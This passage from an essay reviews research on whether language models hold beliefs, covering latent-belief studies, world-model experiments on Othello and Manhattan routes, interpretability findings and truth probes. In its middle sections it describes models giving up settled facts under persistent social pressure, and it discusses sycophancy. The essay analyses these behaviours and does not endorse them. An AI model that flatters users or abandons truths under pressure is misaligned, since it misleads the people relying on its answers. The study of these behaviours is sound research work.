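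Hofweber and colleagues have a different objection, which would stand even if a model behaved perfectly coherently and represented the world internally. They point out that the standard for belief is truth. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it hasn't. In a base model, the standard for every internal state is whether it helps to predict the text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, it would meet that standard, so it can't be a belief. As in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about representation, rewarding accuracy in post-training could change the standard, and the same states could then become beliefs.

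This argument is more careful than most arguments from the training task, because it concerns what a model's states are for rather than what they can do. But it may prove too much, as Alexander's comparison with evolution shows. A flattering falsehood can sometimes serve survival and reproduction better than the truth, yet people still have beliefs, and their false beliefs are still mistakes. So either truth can become the standard for belief without selection for truth, or selection for something else can be close enough. Either could also be the case for a base model.

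### One number behind sixteen answers

If belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, a natural test is to infer a model's belief from some of its answers and see whether it predicts the others. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models in three domains, each with 500 cases. The first domain used patient records from a US health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The third used descriptions of social science experiments, and the model had to forecast which of two conditions would score higher.

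Smolin and Wilder asked the model sixteen questions about each case. They asked for a probability as a number once, for a probability on a five-point scale twice, and for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, thirteen times. One of the decision questions included no further guidance. The other twelve described the stakes in one of three ways, for thresholds of one third, 20%, 10% and 5%. For the one-third threshold, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least a third, asked it about a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, or told it that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. These three versions are the same problem for someone who wants the best result on average.

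Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all sixteen answers. For the decisions with stated stakes, the formula is:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a=1) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit} z - \operatorname{logit}\tau]$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. $\Pr(a=1)$ is the probability that the model acts, for instance by recommending screening, and $\tau$ is the threshold that the instructions imply. The number $\alpha$ accounts for any general tendency towards or against acting, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief.

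Suppose the belief is 0.6 and the threshold one third, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 4$. Their logits are about 0.41 and −0.69, a difference of about 1.10. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives about 4.39, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.99, so the model should nearly always recommend screening. With $\beta = 1$ the probability would be only 0.75, and with $\beta = 0$ it would be 0.5 whatever the model believed. If the belief were 0.2, with $\beta$ still at 4, the model would recommend screening about 6% of the time.

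In the main test, Smolin and Wilder gave each question its own slope and cut-off, estimated from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance. For a screening decision, this meant comparing patients the model chose to screen with patients it didn't. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the screened patient had the higher predicted probability of screening. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

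The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions rose and fell with the inferred belief only weakly and with a lot of noise.

A flexible enough formula could fit almost any behaviour, so it matters how much freedom this one had. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number, and then allowing a more complicated relationship between belief and decision, but neither noticeably improved the predictions. They also estimated the formula on two of the three ways of stating the stakes and tested it on the third, or estimated it on two domains and tested it on the one left out. The predictions stayed very accurate for the most capable models, even when both the wording and the domain were new, but got considerably worse for the weaker ones.

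The weaker models also reacted to wording that shouldn't matter, often needing a stronger belief before acting if the decision was described as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same. They suggest that even a weak model can have something like a degree of belief, though perhaps not one it holds as a probability and then applies as instructed.

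The study has limits, most of them stated in the paper. Every task was a single decision about a yes-or-no question. The analysis excluded cases where a model didn't give a readable answer to all sixteen questions, including 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Someone who thinks belief requires more than predictable behaviour can also accept every number in the paper and still deny that the models believe anything.

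A simple program that computed a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and compared it with the stated threshold, would also do extremely well on the kidney questions. Hardly anyone would say it believed the patient was ill. Interpretationists can reply that such a program is useless for Werewolf, and that what counts is how widely a model is coherent. This is a good reply, but it means that the evidence for belief comes more from coherence across domains and wordings than from a high score in any one of them.

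### Five facts under pressure

Smolin and Wilder's questions didn't involve anyone arguing with the model. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with models at length to look for core beliefs, which people keep even when they can't answer an objection, because so many other beliefs depend on them. For example, someone who loses an argument with a clever flat-earther doesn't usually conclude that the Earth is flat.

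They began each conversation with a false statement: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. Every model rejected it, often in strong terms. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure. They appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether the model could know anything, turned its earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it was arguing. They offered no evidence about the Earth or the Moon. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. The researchers ran each conversation five times, with these results for the two groups:

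| | Eight models of October 2025 | Eight models of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Appeals to friendship and trust | Enough to make all eight give in | Some models resisted |
| What else it took | Usually nothing more | For the resistant models, doubts about their knowledge and then criticism of how they argued |
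| Speed | Typically 3 to 8 turns | Longer for the resistant models |
| Models that never gave in | None | None |

One argument worked particularly well on the newer models. The researchers first got the model to agree that its convictions were "merely distributional weight", a statistical product of its training data. Then they argued that such a system can't rule out any claim, including the false one. Several models accepted this argument and stopped asserting the fact.

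This argument uses the text-only view to persuade the models, and it is a bad one. Where a conviction came from doesn't show that it is unjustified. Most people know the capital of Spain only because they read or heard it somewhere, and they would have believed otherwise if every atlas had listed Barcelona. The models accepted a partly true description of themselves, and then a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. They may have been trained to be modest about themselves, which would make this argument unusually effective.

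Sokol and colleagues conclude that none of the five facts worked as a core belief under these conditions. They don't claim that the models have no core beliefs, and there are several reasons to be cautious even about the narrower conclusion.

A model counted as giving in if it lapsed at least once in five runs, so the results don't show how often the models gave in. The researchers adapted their approach until it worked, which finds weaknesses but exaggerates how easily an ordinary user would run into them. In one place the paper describes stopping as soon as a model gave in, and in another it describes running every conversation for twenty fixed turns. The researchers also didn't try the same script on people.

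The instructions given to the models also matter. One prompt asked the model to state the false claim plainly, with no caveats, as "our shared ground", so a model that complied may just have been following the instruction. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded answers that were openly pretence, but they accept that they couldn't detect unannounced pretence. Suspending judgement is also ambiguous. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes may say that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and still check her change as carefully as before.

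### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the truth, is a less philosophical explanation of why the older models gave in to appeals to friendship. In a 2023 study that Sokol and colleagues summarize, Mrinank Sharma and others found it throughout the assistants trained on human ratings, probably because the raters had preferred agreeable answers. Researchers have since built tests such as TruthDecay to measure sycophancy over several turns of conversation, where a user can repeat and press a claim.

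Developers now try to reduce sycophancy. Sokol and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic's reports that it tested its 4.5 models for sycophancy in long conversations and later trained Opus 4.7 on artificial examples of users pushing back. These are the companies' own accounts, and Opus 4.7 wasn't among the models in the study. The reports are consistent with the February models' greater resistance to social pressure, but Sokol and colleagues can't say whether this training caused it. For the question of belief, it matters whether a model has a better hold on the facts or has only learned to resist the particular kinds of pressure in its training. A kind of pressure that its developers never thought of could test this, because only a model with a better hold on the facts should resist it.

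Under interpretationism, a sycophantic model that tells one user a claim is true and another that it is false may still have a steady belief about the claim, along with a strong tendency to please. People work out someone's beliefs and desires together. A courtier who praises every king's poetry, for example, has opinions about poetry that his praise doesn't reveal. On this reading, sycophancy doesn't prove that a model believes nothing, though it is sometimes taken as proof. But the same reasoning could explain away any behaviour unless the supposed belief also has to show up in answers or actions where there is nobody to please.

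### Consistent answers and firm ones

Smolin and Wilder found that capable models behave as if they had beliefs, while Sokol and colleagues could persuade every model they tested to abandon elementary facts. Both can be right, because they tested different things. Smolin and Wilder asked each question separately, gave the model the same evidence every time, and checked whether its answers were consistent with each other. Sokol and colleagues changed the conversation and checked whether the model kept its answer.

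The first study mostly concerns Schwitzgebel's conditions of consistency and inference, and the second concerns stability. He advises that an attribution of belief\* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. A doctor who asks a model one question depends on its consistency, while someone who argues with a chatbot all night about whether the Moon landing happened depends on its stability. In the second case, "it believes the landing was real" would have poorly predicted what the October models said by the end.

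The two studies are only partly comparable. The kidney and Werewolf questions had uncertain answers, so a sensible model should change its estimate when it reads something new, whereas the five facts were settled and the model read nothing new about them. But Smolin and Wilder found that, in two models, roughly half the variation in stated probabilities on the same case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. A model's own text can therefore shift its estimate considerably without outside pressure, which makes it less surprising that several turns of someone else's text can too. This again raises the question of what owns a belief, because the estimate might belong to the model or only to that conversation.

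Neither study shows what happens to the belief, if there is one, when the model gives in. It may have changed its mind, or it may have said what the user wanted to hear. Putting the two methods together would help to tell these apart. After the model has declared that the Earth is flat, the researchers could stay in the same conversation and set it tasks that depend on the Earth's shape without mentioning the argument, such as estimating the length of a flight from Santiago to Sydney. They could offer it a bet that wins two points if the Earth is flat and loses one if it isn't. By the formula above, a model that really puts the probability of a flat Earth well above a third should usually take the bet. Finally, they could end the exercise and ask the question plainly, as with the schoolboy who named Sydney. The likely patterns and their most natural readings would be:

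| Tasks and bets after giving in | Once the exercise is over | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still assume a round Earth | Says the Earth is round | It only agreed aloud |
| Assume a flat Earth | Says the Earth is round | It kept up a role |
| Assume a flat Earth | Says the Earth is flat | Its belief changed, at least for that conversation |

One of Sokol and colleagues' transcripts already does this to a small extent. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it described a sun circling overhead like a lamp and ships that fade into haze without dipping below the horizon. This rules out the most superficial kind of agreement, but as the researchers point out, a model could write the same thing while merely supposing that the Earth was flat. A further check would be to see whether the model's internal activity changes when it gives in.

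The test would also need to include facts that hardly anything depends on, such as a friend's address, because a core belief is supposed to be harder to dislodge. It should present real evidence too, since a model that never changed its answer would fail Schwitzgebel's stability condition just as badly as one that always did. People should get the same script, because Sokol and colleagues predict that more people than models would admit that they couldn't answer the argument and keep the belief anyway.

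## Whether predicting text builds a model of what the text describes

Sokol and colleagues could see that their models gave in, but not what changed inside them. Looking inside a model can also help settle a more basic dispute over the narrow reading of the process claim. On that reading, a language model tracks only which words go together. The rival hypothesis is that predicting text can build a world model, an internal structure that tracks the things a text describes.

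Suppose that in a story Ana puts a glass jug on a high shelf, and the shelf later collapses. A model might predict that the jug "broke" because words about jugs, collapses and breaking often appear together. Or it might keep a record of where the jug is and predict the word from that. Both methods give the same answer here. Their answers would differ if Ana carried the jug down to the cellar before the collapse, because the jug would be safe even though most of the words would be the same. Even then, a right answer could come from a subtler pattern in the words, so researchers have tried to find the record itself inside the model.

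### Carrying information and using it

An internal state represents the jug's location only if it carries information about the location and the model uses that information. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes versions of both conditions from recent philosophy. Its version of the first is stricter and requires relations among the internal states to match relations among the things they stand for.

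Researchers use a simple classifier, called a probe, to test whether a model's internal activity carries a given piece of information. They record the activity on many texts for which they already know the correct answer, train the probe to predict that answer from the activity, and test it on new texts. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries the information, but the model may not use it, just as a tree doesn't use the record of past droughts in its rings. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from traces of the input, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

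Testing whether the model uses this information requires a causal intervention. The researchers change the activity so that it encodes "cellar" instead of "shelf", and check whether the model then makes the prediction that would be right if the jug were in the cellar. They check for that specific prediction because damaging almost any part of a network will alter its output.

### Othello from lists of moves

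In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on a model that had learned the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, and a list of moves doesn't include its current colour.

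The researchers trained a small GPT model from scratch on such lists, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. It had to predict legal moves, not good ones. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

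Next they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one additional layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same probes on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes work well if they classify pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The model had represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. This makes it less likely that the more complex probes had computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model.

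Finally, Li and colleagues edited the board. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row, and unless it trapped a disc in some other direction it would be illegal. So changing the model's record of one disc should change which moves it predicts. The researchers made the edit by adjusting the internal activity $x$ in small steps:

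$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board they wanted, $p(x)$ is the board the probe reads, $L$ is the loss between the two, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The calculation resembles training, but it changes the model's activity rather than its weights. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers because later layers partly restored the original disc.

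They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed as mistakes. The model's original predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes per position, and its predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. In a further 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are the most persuasive because the model can't have learned what usually follows such a board.

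The experiment shows that prediction can produce a world model, at least for a small world with exact rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This extends the result to more models, but still only for Othello.

### Directions through Manhattan

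A model can also predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks a column at random moves legally in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested whether a model treats a situation the same way regardless of how it arose. They built routes from a street map of Manhattan and a dataset of taxi rides. Each route gave its origin and destination, followed by a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks. On new trips, the model trained on shortest routes nearly always gave a valid route, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe of its internal activations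 could usually identify the current intersection.

But if two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there on. On a test of this, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk model's directions implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added mistakes at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

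Detours were the most striking test. At each turn there was a fixed chance, which the researchers varied from 0% to 75%, that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal one, after which it had to find its own way. The percentages of valid routes were:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
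| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The map stayed the same throughout this test, although people sometimes retell the result as though the researchers had closed 1% of the streets. Each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and the training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would have contained at least one detour. About that many failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route, whereas someone with a map of Manhattan would have taken the next turning.

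Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues found a good map in the random-walk model's internal activity. A probe could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used the map, they chose scenes in which a taxi was one turn from its destination. They then edited the model's activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, also one turn from the destination, where the correct direction was different. In 200 such scenes, the model chose the correct direction for the new intersection 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

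According to the researchers, the model produced an impossible map because it sometimes lost track of its location on a good one. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping codes. When a long route is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training, the signal for the true location weakens and the code for another intersection can take over. The model then gives a direction that is legal at that other intersection but may not be legal at the true one. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for treating identical situations the same way rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so the repair was far from complete.

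In the shortest-route model, by contrast, the probe could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The model whose performance collapsed after a 1% chance of detours therefore did have a poor internal map, and the original verdict on it still looks right. But the impossible street map was drawn from the outputs of a model with a good internal map, so a bad map drawn this way doesn't prove that a model's internal map is bad.

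Vafa and colleagues also tried their tests on language models of the time, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible often differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. This is evidence that GPT-4 handled the puzzles unreliably. Given Beckmann and colleagues' result, it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had no internal record of the seats.

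### Orbits without gravity

In the street-map study there was only one map to find. Planets are harder, because a good predictor could track them at more than one level. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, which it learned to continue almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a model that had learned Newton's law should have learned this task easily. When a program searched for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto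 \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it used forces predicted by a comparison program that had the true masses and positions.

The researchers also gave the orbits to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten correct force values per orbit but no indication that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law appears throughout those models' training text, so having learned the formula evidently didn't guarantee that they would identify a case of it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

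A stated limit of the method is that it can only check for a world model that researchers specify in advance. The orbit model failed the test for Newtonian mechanics, but it might still have represented something else. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the tokens caused part of the failure. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so badly. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

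What the models learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. A probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from models given 100 positions, and the gravitational force almost perfectly from models given only two. The models given 100 also predicted better, so better prediction went with Kepler's ellipse rather than Newton's force. This evidence comes from probes in a simplified version of the original task, and no interventions tested whether the models used what the probes read.

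The orbit studies are evidence against the idea that good prediction automatically leads to the deepest explanation. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a predictor tracks what its data describe. Kepler didn't have the law of gravity either, but his ellipses still described how planets move.

### Rhymes, line lengths and words in waiting

All the models with a clear internal map were small and had learned a single subject. For models that people use, the best evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which can examine Claude's internals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that tend to stand for one thing each. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit" after a line ending in "grab it", became active at the line break, before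 it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature and added another word's, the model wrote a line with a different ending. The same edit elsewhere in the poem had no effect.

This was a qualitative study of one model, and the features came from a second network that only approximates that model. *What's the Plan?* (2026) found similar planning in many models with much simpler methods. The result refutes the idea that a model chooses each word without regard to later ones. But the experiment only tested "rabbit" as a rhyming word, and a model could plan that rhyme without knowing anything about rabbits.

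Another experiment in the 2025 study bears more directly on the dispute. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced those features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento", so the features determined which state's capital the model gave. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that Texas, Austin and Dallas are still only words whose relations the model learned from other words. But that is different from objecting that the model only tracks which names often occur together, because it used the specific relation between a state and its capital.

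The helix-shaped structures that Scott Alexander mentions come from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. If a line holds 80 characters and 74 are used, "iron" will fit after a space but "aluminium" won't. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to calculate how many characters the line has used. Gurnee and colleagues found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens, represents the running total as a position on a curve, and compares that position with the line width to determine whether the next word fits.

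Gurnee and colleagues also checked the curve with interventions, so their evidence is more than a pattern in a plot. This answers Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht's complaint that such work treats statistical artefacts as real things. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds a useful control by showing that, in a small model learning the same task, removing the character count had no effect early in training but hurt the predictions once the curve had formed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine which of them can do the task. Although line length is a fact about the page rather than the world beyond it, it isn't a fact about which words go together.

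In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages the effect of a model's internal activity on later words across many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). If someone asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens might pick up "spider" even though the model answers only "eight".

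The researchers argue that these concepts work like the contents of a global workspace. In one theory of the brain, this workspace holds a small set of contents available for report, reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays out of reach. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the concepts in a band of the model's middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote at Anthropic's invitation and discussed the findings with one of its researchers before the report was final. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

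As evidence about world models, the lens has the opposite weakness to a probe. It identifies activity by its effect on the model's output, so it already covers much of the test for whether the model uses that activity. But a concept can be ready for use without reflecting the situation the text describes. Someone would still have to check that "cellar" is active when the jug is in the cellar, and not merely when the story has mentioned a cellar.

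### Which claim the evidence refutes

The Othello and Manhattan experiments refute the narrow process claim as a general statement about prediction. Two networks trained only to continue sequences formed an internal model of what produced them, and used it. So learning by predicting tokens does not imply that a system lacks such a model.

Whether a language model forms a model of what its text describes depends heavily on its training data. Training on random walks produced a good map, while training on shortest routes produced a poor one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they forced unexpected moves on the two Othello models. The one trained on random games kept playing legally, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random data includes odd situations where shortcuts fail. Experts and efficient drivers avoid those situations, so a model trained on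 their games or routes can often rely on shortcuts.

This makes it risky to apply the best results to language models, since people don't write at random either. They leave out what everyone knows and rarely mention that a jug has stayed where it was. But the training text of a large model is far more varied than a set of taxi routes, and post-training adds problems on which shortcuts fail. Nobody has measured the net effect, which probably varies by subject.

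Models trained to predict also tend to keep only the distinctions that help them predict. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model to state the whole board, the boards it gave often had discs wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. The Manhattan model likewise represents intersections similarly when they allow the same turns. Beckmann and colleagues regard this as useful, because a model that confuses two such places will usually still make a legal move. This tendency is also a reason to expect a language model to represent a situation in detail where text usually depends on the details, and vaguely elsewhere.

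Most of the text-only view still holds. Nobody disputed the claim about output, and the claim about training is still true of base models. The octopus argument also holds in part. The Othello model learned how the squares relate to one another, but nothing in its data connects "C5" with a place on a wooden board. The researchers supplied that connection when they trained the probe. Bender and Koller could accept every result here and say that the model had learned a structure, but not what the structure is about. They can no longer say that a system trained only on form cannot learn this kind of structure.

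The belief claim also stands, but with less support, because philosophers who think that belief requires an inner representation of the world can't simply assume that language models have none. Still, a model can represent a situation without taking it to be real. For example, it can track Ana's jug through a story without believing that the jug exists. Other probes are needed to test whether it separately marks some statements as true.

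A decisive experiment on ordinary language would combine the methods. Researchers could find where a current model records the jug's location, change that record from "shelf" to "cellar", and ask whether the jug broke, whether a small child could reach it, and which room Ana should search. If that one edit changed all the answers correctly, in stories unlike any in the training data, it would be strong evidence for a world model of everyday situations. The results would support the text-only view if the edit changed nothing, or only the next mention of the word "shelf", while rewording the story without moving the jug changed the answers. Wrong answers alone wouldn't be enough, since the Manhattan model gave many despite having a good map inside it. A failed edit in one place wouldn't be enough either, because the model might keep its record somewhere else. The text-only view would need repeated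 failures, using methods that had already found such records in models known to have them.

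## Whether a model keeps an internal record of what is true

A model that tracks Ana's jug through a story has a record of where the jug is, but it may have nothing that distinguishes the story from a report about a real kitchen. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what such a model may lack, which is an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses with other information to work out what to write.

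An internal record of what is true would make clear what it means for a model to say something it takes to be false. Suppose a model playing a schoolboy writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The record would mark that sentence as false if only the boy is mistaken, and as true if the model is mistaken too. Researchers could then tell the two cases apart without relying on the model's answers to further questions.

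There is some reason to expect even a base model to keep an internal record of what is true. Its training text includes encyclopedias, novels and confident errors, and predicting all of them is easier for a system that distinguishes what is true from what a particular writer will say. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis to test. They think describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful if models turn out to have no such record.

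### Representation and action

The fullest case for belief based on a model's inner workings is "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?", which Goldstein and Levinstein published in July 2026. They argue that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they examine the two in turn. For representation, they collect five conditions from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet them all:

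| Condition on an internal state | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board, and places and dates in Llama 2 |
| It affects what the system does | Editing the Othello board changes the predicted moves |
| It takes part in ordinary patterns of reasoning | GPT-4 judges whether an object is a mop much as people do |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | GPT-3 could work out blues from examples of reds |
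| It arose through a process of selection | Training keeps the changes that improve performance |

In the colour experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some shades of red and their names. It could then match names and codes for blues, although it had only processed text. The researchers also used rotated colour codes to check that it wasn't repeating pairs from its training data. In the mop experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 stories about objects such as a bundle of thick cloth on a stick. Like people, it gave more weight to what the object was like and what someone did with it than to why it was made. The experimenters don't conclude that GPT-4 has a causal model of mops.

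The five conditions help to show that a state is about something, but not that the model takes it to be true. So Goldstein and Levinstein call representation a first step towards belief.

They are much less confident about action. They think it depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. For instance, a player who wants to win a trading game should still want to win after someone rewords the rules. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests plans of the right kind, but that the data are "not decisive". Smolin and Wilder's results add only a little, because each of their tasks was a single decision and a plan extends over many.

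### The search for a direction of truth

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for a truth mark without telling the probe which statements are true. This is attractive because a probe trained on people's labels may learn what people call true, and because nobody can supply labels for open questions. Burns and colleagues relied on logic instead. Whatever P says, exactly one of P and not-P is true, so the probabilities that the probe gives them should add up to 1. For each such pair, training reduces this loss:

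$$\big[p(P) + p(\text{not-}P) - 1\big]^2 + \big[\min\big(p(P),\, p(\text{not-}P)\big)\big]^2$$

The squared term on the left penalises pairs of probabilities that don't sum to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by giving 0.5 every time, so the other term penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

The constraint alone does not identify truth. A probe that gives every truth 0.1 and every falsehood 0.9 has the same low loss as one that does the reverse, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Herrmann and Levinstein add that many properties besides truth obey the same logic, such as being true in some other possible world. In the world of the stories, "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true and its negation is false, so a probe for truth in fiction could also satisfy the constraint.

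Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to labelled statements in 2023. One of their probes averages the model's internal activity over true statements, does the same for false ones, and takes the difference between the averages:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. The further a statement lies along it, the more likely the probe is to call the statement true. Marks and Tegmark found that in sufficiently large models, true and false statements separated clearly along such a direction. To test whether the models used this direction, they asked whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true and pushed the activity towards the false side. This could change how the model treated the statement.

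Levinstein and Herrmann found a serious weakness in earlier truth probes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained theirs on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would score, even after some training on other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded statements with negations.

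An invented example shows how a probe can fail like this even if the model does mark truth. Suppose the model's internal activity consists of two numbers. The middle column of scores comes from a probe trained only on the two statements without "not", and the last column comes from a probe trained on all four. Each probe uses the difference between the average activity for true statements and the average for false ones, which is (2, 2) for the first probe and (2, 0) for the second. A positive score means "true".

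| Statement | Activity | Score without training on "not" | Score with training on "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

One of the two numbers records whether the statement is true, while the other also depends on whether it contains "not". A probe trained without negated statements has no examples that distinguish them. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler concluded in 2024 that real models contain two such directions. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the one that tracks truth regardless of negation carries over to new statements and unfamiliar topics. They also cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues as evidence that many of the problems with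 negation can be overcome.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer. Researchers have to train and test their probes on settled facts, which are also easy to check online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. A probe might track any of these properties instead of truth. Researchers can use common misconceptions to test whether a probe tracks popular opinion, but not to rule out that it tracks expert opinion, because experts supplied the answers.

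### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test is enough, and propose four criteria. The better a state meets each one, the more useful it is to treat that state as a belief.

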